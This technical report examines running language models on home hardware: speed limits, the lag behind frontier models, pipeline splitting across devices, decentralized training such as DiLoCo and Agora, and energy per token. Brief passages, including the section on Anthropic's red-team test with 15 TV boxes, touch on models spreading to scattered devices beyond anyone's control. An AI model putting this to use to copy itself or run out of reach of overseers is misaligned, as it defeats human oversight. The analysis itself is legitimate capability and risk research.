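"Shared" means the processor and graphics chip use the same memory, as in Apple's Mac Studio. In the names of the two largest models, the number after the A is the number of active parameters in billions. Such big models can run at all quickly because they use only their active parameters for each token.

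The measured speed for the 24 GB card comes from a blog, Intelligibberish (2026). The speed for the 32 GB card comes from Kim, who used a workstation card with about the same bandwidth. These speeds are roughly 60% and 50% of the cards' limits. If phones and laptops fall equally short of their limits, an eight-billion-parameter model on a phone would write eight to ten tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads.

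Good measurements for the weakest devices are hard to find. Intelligibberish gives more than 60 tokens a second for Gemma 4 E2B on unnamed "edge hardware". At 1.5 GB per token, that speed requires reading more than 90 GB a second, which is more than a typical phone can manage, so the figure probably comes from a faster device or from a version of the model that reads less per token. On a TV box, even the rule's upper limit is slow for a model that thinks before it answers. To run anything much larger, people have to link several boxes, as Anthropic's researchers did.

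Software can let a computer run a model too large for its graphics card's memory. *Run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Gaming PC* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a free installer that runs a 125-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a computer with a 12 GB gaming card. At 4 bits the weights take more than 60 GB, so most of them must stay in the computer's ordinary memory. *Alibaba's latest Qwen 4 model lowers the barrier for local AI* (Downing, 2026) reports on a model designed for this kind of arrangement. Of its 57 billion parameters, 20 billion form a lookup table that can stay on a solid-state drive, and the rest need 21 to 25 GB at 4 bits.

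A 512 GB desktop could hold Alibaba's largest open model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, because Unsloth's smallest copy takes 397 GB, at about 1.3 bits per weight. Very large models seem to tolerate compression better than small ones, but 1.3 bits is well below the level at which the 27-billion-parameter model starts to fail. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) uses the term "brain damage" for the results of testing a 1-bit copy of that smaller model.

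More memory doesn't always mean a better model either. Qwen3.6-27B beat the older and much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on every major coding test Alibaba Cloud reported. By those results, a gaming card running the newer model was better for coding at home than a desktop with more memory running the older one.

### How far home hardware lags

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on consumer hardware lag behind frontier models. They looked at open models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090, a top gaming card that then cost under $2,500. By their estimate, these models reached a given level of capability 6 to 12 months after a frontier model first did.

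They used four measures:

- GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions
- MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests
- LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one

Longterm Wiki's summary gives the lag as six months on the Intelligence Index, seven on each of the question sets and twelve on LMArena.

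Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025, is one possible example in their data. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 60% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the previous October, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude scored 77%. Tuning could explain the difference, but MMLU-Pro also depends more on remembered facts, and a model with four billion parameters can't store as many.

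Epoch AI's newer estimates cover open models of any size, including ones far too big for a gaming card. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity in October.

Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters and would take up about 18 GB at 4 bits, scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 on its release in April 2025. By this rough comparison, a home-sized model was close to the frontier of ten months earlier, a lag still within the range Somala and Emberson found. The uncertainty is large, since Qwen's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151.

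### Small models in 2026

By Qwen's own figures, Qwen3.8-27B roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model released six months earlier. Qwen3.8-27B did better at repairing software and operating a computer, and worse at command-line work and hard factual questions. The table compares it with its predecessor, with Opus 4.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 scores come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June, two months before Qwen3.8-27B came out.

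| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 | 80.3 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 | 88.0 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 | 85.0 |
| Expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 | 59.0 |

The small model nearly matches Mythos 5 at operating a computer but is far behind on expert questions. This may be because a model with 27 billion parameters has less room for facts, and clicking through menus takes little stored knowledge.

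These comparisons are loose, because companies run the tests with different agent software and Qwen corrected some faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks. Independent runs support Qwen's reported 42% on DeepSWE, up from 13% for the predecessor. Kim's run of the 16-bit model scored 39%, and Unsloth's scored about 40%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen reports 73%, but Kim measured 63% and Unsloth 59%. Although the tests differed in agent software and Kim left out a few tasks, a home user should probably expect results nearer the lower figures.

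Other models of this size can be much weaker. At 16-bit precision, Jang and colleagues' telecom agents solved 96% of tasks with Qwen3.6-27B and 67% with Gemma 4 31B. Differences between models of similar size can be as large as those between generations, so a single figure for "home AI" would be misleading.

The TerminalBytes writer left Qwen3.8-27B running on a Mac Studio for ten days to summarize news feeds and rename scanned documents, and calls it "the first local model I've trusted enough to leave alone with mundane stuff". Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) describes three hours of coding-agent work on a laptop with 64 GB of shared memory. Frontier models have limits on real work too. Hong (2026) gave six models Epoch AI's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the organization sets for its employees.

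### A lag is not a gap

A lag in months says when the frontier was where home models are now. It doesn't say how far ahead the frontier is today. If *F*(*t*) is the best frontier score at time *t* and *H*(*t*) the best score on home hardware, the lag *L* and the gap *G* are:

*H*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*),  *G* = *F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)

The capability gap is the progress frontier models made during the lag. If frontier models improve twice as fast and the lag stays at ten months, the gap doubles.

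Qwen 3.5 Flash was about ten months behind when it appeared in February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on the Capabilities Index, nearly 12 points higher. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also distinguishes the time lag from the score gap, using another index. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

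Frontier models have since improved again. The highest Capabilities Index score in Epoch AI's May data was 159. In October, *The Epoch Brief* put Gemini 4 Argon at 166, just below the two leaders (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone who wants help with programming or scanned documents cares about how capable the home model is, and a better model elsewhere doesn't make it less useful. The gap between home and frontier models matters more in contests against people who use frontier models, such as those between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

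## Splitting one model across many home devices

People can run a model too large for any one of their devices by splitting it into parts, one per device, and having the devices pass intermediate results to one another. Data centers split large models the same way, but over far faster links.

### Two ways to divide a model

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in a list of numbers called the hidden state, changes it and passes it to the next layer. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, has 80 layers and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers.

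In pipeline splitting, each machine holds a run of consecutive layers. The first machine runs the token through its layers and sends the hidden state to the second, and so on. The last machine picks the next token and sends it back to the first, which starts the next round. Splitting the model this way adds memory, but only one machine at a time works on a given conversation, so the model generates text no faster than it would on a single machine with enough memory.

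Tensor splitting instead divides every layer among the machines. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the hidden state by large tables of weights. Each machine holds a slice of every table and does its share of the multiplication. The machines then add up their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce, and none can start the next multiplication until it is finished. Since all the machines work on the same token at once, this method can speed up a single conversation, but only if the exchanges are very quick.

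Erdil counts up to four all-reduces in each layer, one after another, which makes 320 per token for Llama 2 70B. For *N* chips, Erdil approximates the total delay as:

delay per token = layers × all-reduces per layer × 2(√*N* − 1) × delay per hop

A hop between data-center chips takes about a microsecond, so splitting a model across 16 chips adds about 2 milliseconds of delay per token. Between distant homes, a hop can take 50 milliseconds, and the same number of hops adds 96 seconds per token, so tensor splitting does not work between homes. Inside one house, where a message might take a quarter of a millisecond over an ordinary network cable, the delay is about half a second per token. Faster cables can reduce it further in a small private cluster.

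Even data centers try to use tensor splitting only within a single server, where the links are fastest, and use pipeline splitting between servers, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026). A third option, for mixture-of-experts models, is to put different experts on different machines, but the machines then have to exchange data in every layer that contains experts, which causes the same problem as tensor splitting. Systems that run models over the internet therefore nearly always use pipeline splitting.

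### Delay

A pipeline needs one message per machine for each token, including the one that goes back to the start. With 15 machines and 50 milliseconds per hop, the messages alone take 0.75 seconds. One conversation can therefore never exceed about 1.3 tokens a second, however fast the chips are. In general, for *n* machines and a delay of *d* seconds per hop:

tokens per second ≤ 1 / (*n* × *d*)

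| Machines in the pipeline | 1 ms per hop (same building) | 20 ms per hop | 50 ms per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 67 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 125 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The last row is roughly what a model with five trillion parameters would need. Its 4-bit weights would fill 125 gaming cards with 24 GB each if each card kept 4 GB free for other data. At 50 milliseconds per hop, a 500-word answer would take about 70 minutes. A few machines with a lot of memory are much faster than many small ones because each extra machine adds a hop.

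The limit applies to each conversation separately, since the machines can work on other conversations while one conversation's data is traveling. Suppose each of 15 machines needs 10 milliseconds for its share of a token. One token then takes 0.9 seconds, including 0.75 seconds of network delay, so the user gets 1.1 tokens a second. Each machine could process 100 tokens a second, so the group could produce 100 tokens a second with 90 conversations in progress. It would need enough users to keep that many conversations going and enough memory for 90 key-value caches. With fewer conversations, the machines are idle part of the time. Engineers call these idle periods pipeline bubbles, and *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) lists them among the method's main drawbacks.

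Speculative decoding helps a split model more than one on a single machine, because the pipeline can check several drafted tokens in one trip. If the large model accepts enough of them that each trip yields four tokens, the 15-machine pipeline can produce about five tokens a second instead of 1.3. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a system for office computers that uses speculative decoding. With two PCs and a simulated delay of 100 milliseconds per hop, the system remained fast enough for interactive use, while plain pipeline splitting did not.

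### Data

While a model is generating text, the amount of data is a smaller problem than the delay. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers takes 16 KB at two bytes per number. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second can send that in about 7 milliseconds.

Reading a prompt involves sending much more data than generating a token, because the machines have to pass on a hidden state for every token in the prompt. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that comes to 164 MB per hop, which takes just over a minute to send at 20 megabits a second. If each of 15 machines waited for the whole prompt before sending anything, the transfers would take about 15 minutes. Sending the prompt in pieces of 500 tokens cuts this to a little under two minutes, because one machine can receive the second piece while the next receives the first.

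Batching doesn't reduce the data sent per user. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* reports that each message grows in proportion to the number of requests and the length of the prompts.

Compression can help, and a developer can design a model for it. Avraham and colleagues trained a model whose hidden states always stay within a small set of directions, which are stored on every machine in advance. Each machine sends only the position along each of those directions, which cuts the data about a hundredfold with no loss. At that rate, the 10,000-token prompt would take less than a second per hop. However, the model has to be trained with this constraint from the start, so the method doesn't work on existing open-weight models.

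### Machines that come and go

A pipeline stops if any of its parts is missing. If each of 15 machines is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are available together 0.95¹⁵ of the time, or 46%. With a second copy of every part on another machine, both copies of a part are missing only 0.25% of the time, so the pipeline is available 0.9975¹⁵ of the time, or 96%.

For the 125-machine pipeline, the same calculation gives a much worse result. The pipeline would be complete 0.16% of the time with one copy of each part, 73% with two copies, and 98% with three, which would take 375 machines. These figures are optimistic because they assume that machines fail independently. A power cut or a fault at an internet provider can take many home machines offline at once, including every copy of a part if the copies are in the same neighborhood.

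When a machine drops out, the key-value cache for its layers is lost, so a spare copy of those layers is not enough to continue the conversation. Petals, an early system for running models over the internet, has the user's computer keep a copy of everything it sends to each server. If a server drops out, the user's computer resends that data to a replacement, which recomputes the cache. With a hidden state the size of Llama 2 70B's and an agent's typical context of 92,000 tokens, resending the data would take ten minutes at 20 megabits a second.

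In Avraham and colleagues' training run, about 60 volunteers' machines took part at any one time, and there were 607 departures over roughly five weeks, so a machine stayed for about three days on average. At that rate, a pipeline of 15 such machines would lose a member about every five hours. By comparison, the 16,384 data-center chips in Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one per chip in nearly six years. The comparison is uneven because many volunteers probably left by choice, but a system built on home machines has to cope with both voluntary departures and failures.

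### Systems that run split models

Researchers in the BigScience project, an open collaboration on large language models, released Petals in 2022. Volunteers hosted consecutive layers of a model on their graphics cards, and a user's computer found a chain of volunteers that together covered the whole model. By 2023 the project reported up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B, which few people had a home computer large enough to hold at the time. At that speed, each token takes 167 milliseconds, enough for three network hops of 50 milliseconds each, so the fastest runs must have used short chains or nearby machines.

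Later systems have improved on this by planning the work better. Helix, presented in 2025, treats unequal graphics cards and network links as a flow problem and looks for the arrangement that processes the most tokens per second. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) identifies communication between machines as the main bottleneck and presents BloomBee, a system that concentrates on it. BloomBee produced up to 1.76 times as many tokens as Petals and Helix and cut the average delay by up to 43%, but it is intended for offline work, where total output matters more than how long any one user waits.

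Splitting a model that fits on one PC can produce less than running a separate copy on each machine. In the Intel office system, two PCs serving two users produced 1.79 times as much as one PC serving one user. That one PC could hold the whole model, so two separate copies would have produced about twice as much, without any traffic between the PCs. Splitting makes sense only if the larger model is sufficiently better than the best one that fits on a single machine. Petals' users gained a great deal in 2023, when small models were weak, but the gain is smaller now that a single gaming card can run a capable coding agent.

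### Anthropic's 15 television boxes

Zhou and Freeman ran a fairly large model across 15 television boxes, the weakest hardware on which anyone has reported doing this. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous uses of AI, bought the off-brand Android devices, each with 4 GB of memory, for about $825 in all. The model was Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about four billion active parameters, according to *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

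The researchers set up the system themselves, without an AI agent. They shrank the model by quantization, divided its layers among the boxes and connected them. They were testing whether the hardware could run a model this way, and they used their own boxes, which were presumably on one local network and were not scattered across people's homes. Anthropic separately tested whether agents could install models on new devices.

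The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or one about every 2.6 seconds, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour. 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), another Chinese report, attributes the slowness to the pipeline, in which each box has to wait for the one before it. That explains why 15 boxes were no faster than one would have been, but not why each token took so long. At 4 bits, the active weights come to about 2 GB per token. A box that reads 10 GB a second would need 0.2 seconds to read them, and the total is the same if 15 boxes each read a share in turn. The other 2.4 seconds must have gone to some combination of arithmetic, software overhead and the local network.

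Moving the same boxes to 15 different homes would reduce the speed from 0.39 to about 0.3 tokens a second, because at 50 milliseconds per hop the internet would add 0.75 seconds to each token. The boxes' weak processors would still limit the speed more than the connection. With gaming cards, the connection matters more, since a good card needs only a few milliseconds to compute its share of a token.

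The experiment is also weak evidence about larger models. At 4 bits, the model it used takes about 13 GB, or less than 1 GB per box, so the boxes had memory to spare. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters would take 500 GB and need well over a hundred such boxes.

### Work that can wait

At one token a second or less, a person can't hold a normal conversation with a model. Agents are also too slow at this speed, because each step depends on the result of the last. A programming job that requires writing 50,000 tokens would take the 15-machine pipeline nearly 11 hours at 1.3 tokens a second, and the television boxes a day and a half. Adding machines doesn't speed up a single job of this kind.

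A slow network is better suited to large batches of independent tasks, such as translating an archive, labeling photographs, summarizing thousands of documents or writing training text for other models. One document can take an hour if many others are being processed at the same time. If the television boxes kept 15 documents in progress, they could in principle approach six tokens a second in total, or about 380,000 words a day. The H100 that Verma tested produced more than 17,000 tokens a second, though with a smaller model.

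For many of these tasks, running a small model in full on each device would be simpler and faster. Someone with 15 gaming computers who wants to summarize documents should probably run a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model on each one. Splitting a larger model across the computers is useful if the task is too difficult for the 27-billion-parameter model and the result can wait.

Harmful software may also be able to tolerate slow output. 爱范儿 points out that low speed does not stop a program that can run in the background for a long time.

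### Training with rare synchronization

Training a new model on dispersed hardware puts much heavier demands on the network than inference does. In the standard method, called data parallelism, each machine has its own copy of the model and works on different text. At each step, every machine calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing which way to adjust it. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical.

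The gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, the gradient is 20 GB and takes more than 13 minutes to send at 200 megabits a second. If the calculation for one step takes ten seconds, the machines spend nearly 99% of their time waiting for the transfer.

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the waiting by synchronizing rarely. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Every machine starts from the same shared weights θ and trains alone for a few hundred steps; the original experiments often used 500. Machine *i* ends up with its own weights θᵢ. The machines then average the changes they have made and apply the average to the shared weights:

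θ ← θ − η × average(θ − θᵢ)

If η is 1, this replaces the shared weights with the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous update and makes progress steadier. Every machine then starts again from the new shared weights. In the example above, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds and sending the result takes 800 seconds, so the machines now spend about 86% of the time calculating.

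The copies drift apart between synchronizations, and their average may be worse than a model trained on one cluster that synchronizes at every training step. In practice the loss of quality has been small. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on servers spread over three continents.

DiLoCo does not solve the memory problem, because each participant has to hold the whole model along with its gradient and the optimizer's running averages, which together take several times as much memory as the weights alone. INTELLECT-1's participants had servers with data-center chips, and a person with one gaming card couldn't have joined.

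### Pluralis-8B

Avraham and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research combined infrequent synchronization with pipeline splitting so that gaming cards could take part in training. Their system, Agora, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. During that time, 330 outside machines contributed.

Agora divided the model into seven stages, and several machines held a copy of each stage. Lightweight programs called trainers sent each piece of text through one machine per stage, then back in reverse order to compute the gradients. The trainers gave more work to faster machines and skipped any that had stopped responding. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged a different 5% of their weights while training continued, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. This method is related to DiLoCo, which averages all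 the weights at once.

The model's error on its training text fell almost as fast as in a reference run that used the same compression on a dedicated cluster. Agora processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of rated capacity, 63% as many as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. In smaller tests with a one-billion-parameter model, learning slowed noticeably only when more than about 15% of the expected machines failed to complete the averaging rounds, and it recovered once the failing machines were gone.

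Network delay slowed contributors' machines. Those with delays of up to 20 milliseconds processed an average of 98 batches a minute, while those with delays of 60 to 80 milliseconds processed 58. Delay accounts for only part of this 40% drop, because half of the machines in the shortest-delay group had an L40S, a data-center card that did well in this system, and none in the longest-delay group did. Bandwidth above the required minimum of 200 megabits a second made no visible difference, because the compressed messages were small.

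Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, which excluded most homes. Half of the contributors' machines had more than 500 GB of ordinary memory, which suggests that many were rented or professional servers.

The run also depended on Pluralis. Only the company's machines held the first and last stages, and four more worked in each of the five middle stages. Pluralis ran 44 machines in all, compared with about 60 from outside at any one time. If its machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those at the ends, it supplied slightly more than half of the computing power. Only its machines did the averaging, and a single service run by the company decided who could join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", so a court order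 to the company could have stopped it.

Pluralis hopes to remove this dependence and to build models that no participant ever holds in full. This would make a model harder to steal but easier to lose. An open-weight model survives as long as one person keeps the file, whereas a model split this way is lost if all the machines holding any one of its stages leave.

### Distance from the frontier

Pluralis calculates that training Pluralis-8B took 3.08×10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 16,000 times as many, which Agora would have needed nearly 1,800 years to perform at its average pace. All the machines in the run, including Pluralis's own, had a combined rated power equal to about 40 H100s, compared with 700,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

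Larger models have been trained over the internet, though on more powerful hardware. The largest by early 2026 was Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants trained it with a method from the DiLoCo family, using servers that each had several data-center chips. Training took about 4.8×10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

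A December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI similarly estimated that the largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. It found that compute for internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. That is a long time to extend a trend that began with tiny experiments, and much of the growth came from participants using data-center chips, who would not take part if the data centers closed.

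Larger models should be better suited to being split across machines over the internet. Avraham and colleagues point out that doubling the length of a model's hidden state doubles the data the machines send but quadruples the arithmetic they do, so each machine spends a smaller share of its time on communication. The benefit shrinks if the larger model has to be divided into more stages, because each stage adds a round trip.

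Recruiting and coordinating enough machines looks harder. To match Grok 4's training in 100 days at Agora's efficiency, a network would need nearly 700,000 machines like the ones in that run. The world may well have that many suitable graphics cards, but Agora limited itself to 60 outside machines at a time. When they joined, the shared directory that machines used to find one another initially became nine to ten times slower.

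Epoch AI has also studied a different kind of decentralized training, in which a developer spreads one very large run over about two dozen data centers connected by dedicated fiber. It judged this feasible at a scale of 10 gigawatts. The developer would depend less on any single site or power station, but would still need data centers whose owner a government could find.

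## Energy per answer and a small cluster run on solar power

A computer that can hold a good model still needs electricity to run it. Engineers compare machines by joules per token, the energy a machine uses for each token it writes. One joule is one watt for one second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. For a machine that draws *P* watts and writes *R* tokens a second for all its users together:

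joules per token = *P* / *R*

A gaming card that draws 350 watts and generates 30 tokens a second for one user consumes about 12 joules per token. A 500-word answer therefore takes about 2.2 Wh, though batching, which processes several requests together, lowers the energy per answer.

### Measurements from phones to data-center chips

*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-bit Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on two phones, a gaming laptop and a Raspberry Pi single-board computer with an added Hailo AI chip. Each device wrote the same essay 20 times in a row. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 models of up to seven billion parameters on a midrange gaming card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested newer gaming cards with several requests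 at once. The table compares some of their results with Verma's for the H100.

| Machine | Model | Requests at once | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S24 Ultra phone | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4 bits | 1 | 0.15 |
| Raspberry Pi with Hailo chip | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4 bits | 1 | 0.27 |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4 bits | 1 | 0.30 |
| RTX 4060 Ti gaming card | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 0.27 |
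| RTX 4060 Ti gaming card | Mistral 7B | 1 | 2.4 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | Gemma 3 27B, 8,000-token prompts | 4 | 3.1 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | GPT-OSS-20B | 64 | 0.09 |
| H100 | Qwen3-8B, 16 bits | 1 | 4.70 |
| H100 | Qwen3-8B, 16 bits | 64 | 0.10 |
| H100 | Qwen3-32B, 4 bits | 1 | 8.16 |
| H100 | Qwen3-32B, 4 bits | 64 | 0.23 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The graphics card figures leave out the rest of the computer. The phone's figure leaves out the energy for reading the prompt, which took the S24 Ultra longer than writing the answer because of a software setting. The whole test used 7% of the phone's battery, which holds about 19 Wh, so its total energy use was nearer 0.4 joules per token. The Raspberry Pi's figure is also doubtful because it rests on a measured draw of 1.9 watts, while Tummalapalli and colleagues give an idle draw of about 3.5 watts for the same setup.

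Much of the phone's advantage over an H100 serving one user comes from running a smaller model. To generate each token with its 16-bit, eight-billion-parameter model, the H100 reads about 20 times as many bytes as the phone and uses about 12 times as much energy.

A mixture-of-experts model does not always save energy. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only three billion parameters per token, but with one request on the H100, Verma measured 6.67 joules per token, more than for the eight-billion-parameter model. With 64 requests, it still used about twice as much. Different requests use different experts, so with a full batch the chip probably has to read most of the model.

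Newer data-center chips usually use less energy. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100 at equal delays, and the B200 used less energy in 79 to 88% of cases. The exceptions mostly involved small models that could not fully use the larger chip, or tight limits on delay.

### The same models on phones and on a server

*The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) compared phones with a server running the same models. It tested 18 combinations of model and quantization, using models with one to four billion parameters, on an iPhone 14, a Pixel 8 and a server with an Nvidia A100, which is one generation older than the H100. On average, the phones used three times as much energy per token as the server handling 100 prompts together. But when the server handled one prompt at a time, it used 5.4 times as much energy per token as it did with 100. A phone therefore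 used a little over half as much energy per token as a server serving one person.

On both phones, 4-bit models used the least energy. Going down to 2 bits made the files smaller and the models less accurate, but it did not save more energy, probably because the chip had to do extra work to unpack the weights.

A phone also uses energy when a data center runs the model, since its screen and radio stay on. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EnerInfer*, measured a phone's power use while a model polished a text. The phone drew about 38% more power when the model ran on it than when the model ran in the cloud.

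### Answers per charge

The number of answers a phone can write on one charge is:

answers per charge = battery capacity in Wh × 3,600 / (joules per token × tokens per answer)

In a test by Tummalapalli and colleagues, an iPhone 16 Pro lost 5% of its charge over 20 answers of 819 tokens (about 600 words) each. At that rate, a full charge would last for 400 answers. The S24 Ultra lost 7% over 20 slightly shorter answers, which projects to about 290 per charge. Both projections are based on a small drop in the battery reading, so they could easily be off by a fifth.

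Larger models drain the battery faster. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that a 4-bit, four-billion-parameter model on the same kind of iPhone used 9.5 watts for 36.8 seconds per answer. That is 350 joules, so the phone's battery, which holds about 14 Wh, could power roughly 140 such answers.

Models that reason at length use far more energy per answer. If energy grows in proportion to model size, a four-billion-parameter model takes about 0.4 joules per token on the iPhone. A competition mathematics problem that needs 21,000 tokens, as in Lian and colleagues' tests, would use 17% of the battery, so the phone could attempt about six on one charge. On their gaming card, Zähl and colleagues found that a model with only 0.8 billion parameters used an unusually large amount of energy per prompt because it reasoned before answering.

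Running AI on a phone also wears out the battery. Guégain and Coignion assume that a phone battery lasts 1,000 full charges. Someone who used a full charge on AI every day would reach that limit in under three years, even without counting ordinary use. Many people then replace the whole phone, and manufacturing the phone accounts for 88 to 90% of the climate impact that Guégain and Coignion calculate for local answers.

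### Slowing from heat

Phones have no fans, so they heat up and slow down during a long session. In the 20-answer test, the iPhone began at 40.5 tokens a second, dropped sharply by the third answer and settled at 23.7. The S24 Ultra slowed less, from a peak of 12.2 to about 10.4, but only because Tummalapalli and colleagues had turned off its screen and chosen less demanding settings. In earlier runs without those settings, the phone's operating system had forced the graphics chip down to its lowest speed.

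Zou and colleagues found that the back of a phone running at full speed passed 42 °C, their comfort limit, in 100 seconds and 45 °C in 200 seconds. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that slowing down can increase the total energy an answer takes, because the rest of the phone stays on for longer.

A phone can avoid some of this by running slower from the start. When Zou and colleagues slowed the AI processor and the memory enough to cut output by 20%, measured in tokens per second, those two parts produced 40% more tokens per joule. On a fast phone, a reader would hardly notice the slowdown. An agent that works unattended for an hour also benefits, though its job takes longer.

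### Intelligence per watt

Energy per token doesn't tell anyone whether the answer was any good. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who work at Stanford University and the company Together AI, therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average power the chip draws:

intelligence per watt = share of questions answered correctly / average watts

Researchers tested more than 20 models on a million real chat and reasoning questions. Each model used at most 20 billion parameters per token. The best local setup of 2025 scored 5.3 times as high as the best of 2023. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The share of questions that the best single local model could answer rose from 23% to 71% over the same period.

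Local models could handle the headline 88.7% of questions only if someone always picked the right model out of more than 20 for each question, which no one can do in advance. For chat, a local answer counted as correct if another AI model judged it at least as good as a large open model's answer. All the questions were single exchanges, not the long tasks that agents do. The 71% for one model is a better guide to what a home user would have seen in 2025, and models have improved since.

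The measure also favors slow chips because it leaves out how long the chip runs. With the same four-billion-parameter model, the iPhone scored about seven times as high per watt as a workstation card. But the card took 2.5 seconds per answer while the phone took 36.8, so the card used only 550 joules per answer to the phone's 350. The card also answered more questions correctly (44.5% against 38%). Measured by accuracy per joule, the phone scored only about a third higher than the card.

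Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that a B200 was 2.3 times as energy-efficient as an Apple M4 Max, even when each served one user. Their data for that comparison, which used an eight-billion-parameter model, imply that the Mac drew about 350 watts, more than twice its maximum of 145. At 145 watts, it would have used about the same energy per answer as the B200. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) favors Apple, estimating that an Nvidia L4 uses 2.4 times as much energy per token as an Apple M2 Pro when running an 11-billion-parameter model for one user. The estimate is based on the chips' rated power instead of measurements, and the paper notes that Apple's advantage largely disappears once large Nvidia chips serve many users.

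### When local use takes less energy

Google has published the most complete figure for a commercial service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules, in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Machines on standby used about 0.02 Wh, as did the building's cooling and power supply. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centers gives a lower figure of 0.10 Wh per prompt.

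Long prompts use much more energy than the median, and Google did not publish the size of the model or the length of the answers, but the figure still gives a sense of scale. The iPhone used 350 joules, well under half of Google's total, but its answer came from a far weaker model. The 350-watt gaming card at the start of this section, running a model of about 30 billion parameters for one person, used nine times as much energy as the median Gemini prompt.

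Local use therefore saves energy mainly when a small model is good enough and the device is already on. In a simulation of 80 million questions, Saad-Falcon and colleagues sent easy questions to small models on Macs and the rest to a large model in a data center. This took 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model, assuming the sorting software was right 80% of the time. The saving came from using smaller models, and a data center could save even more by running them in large batches.

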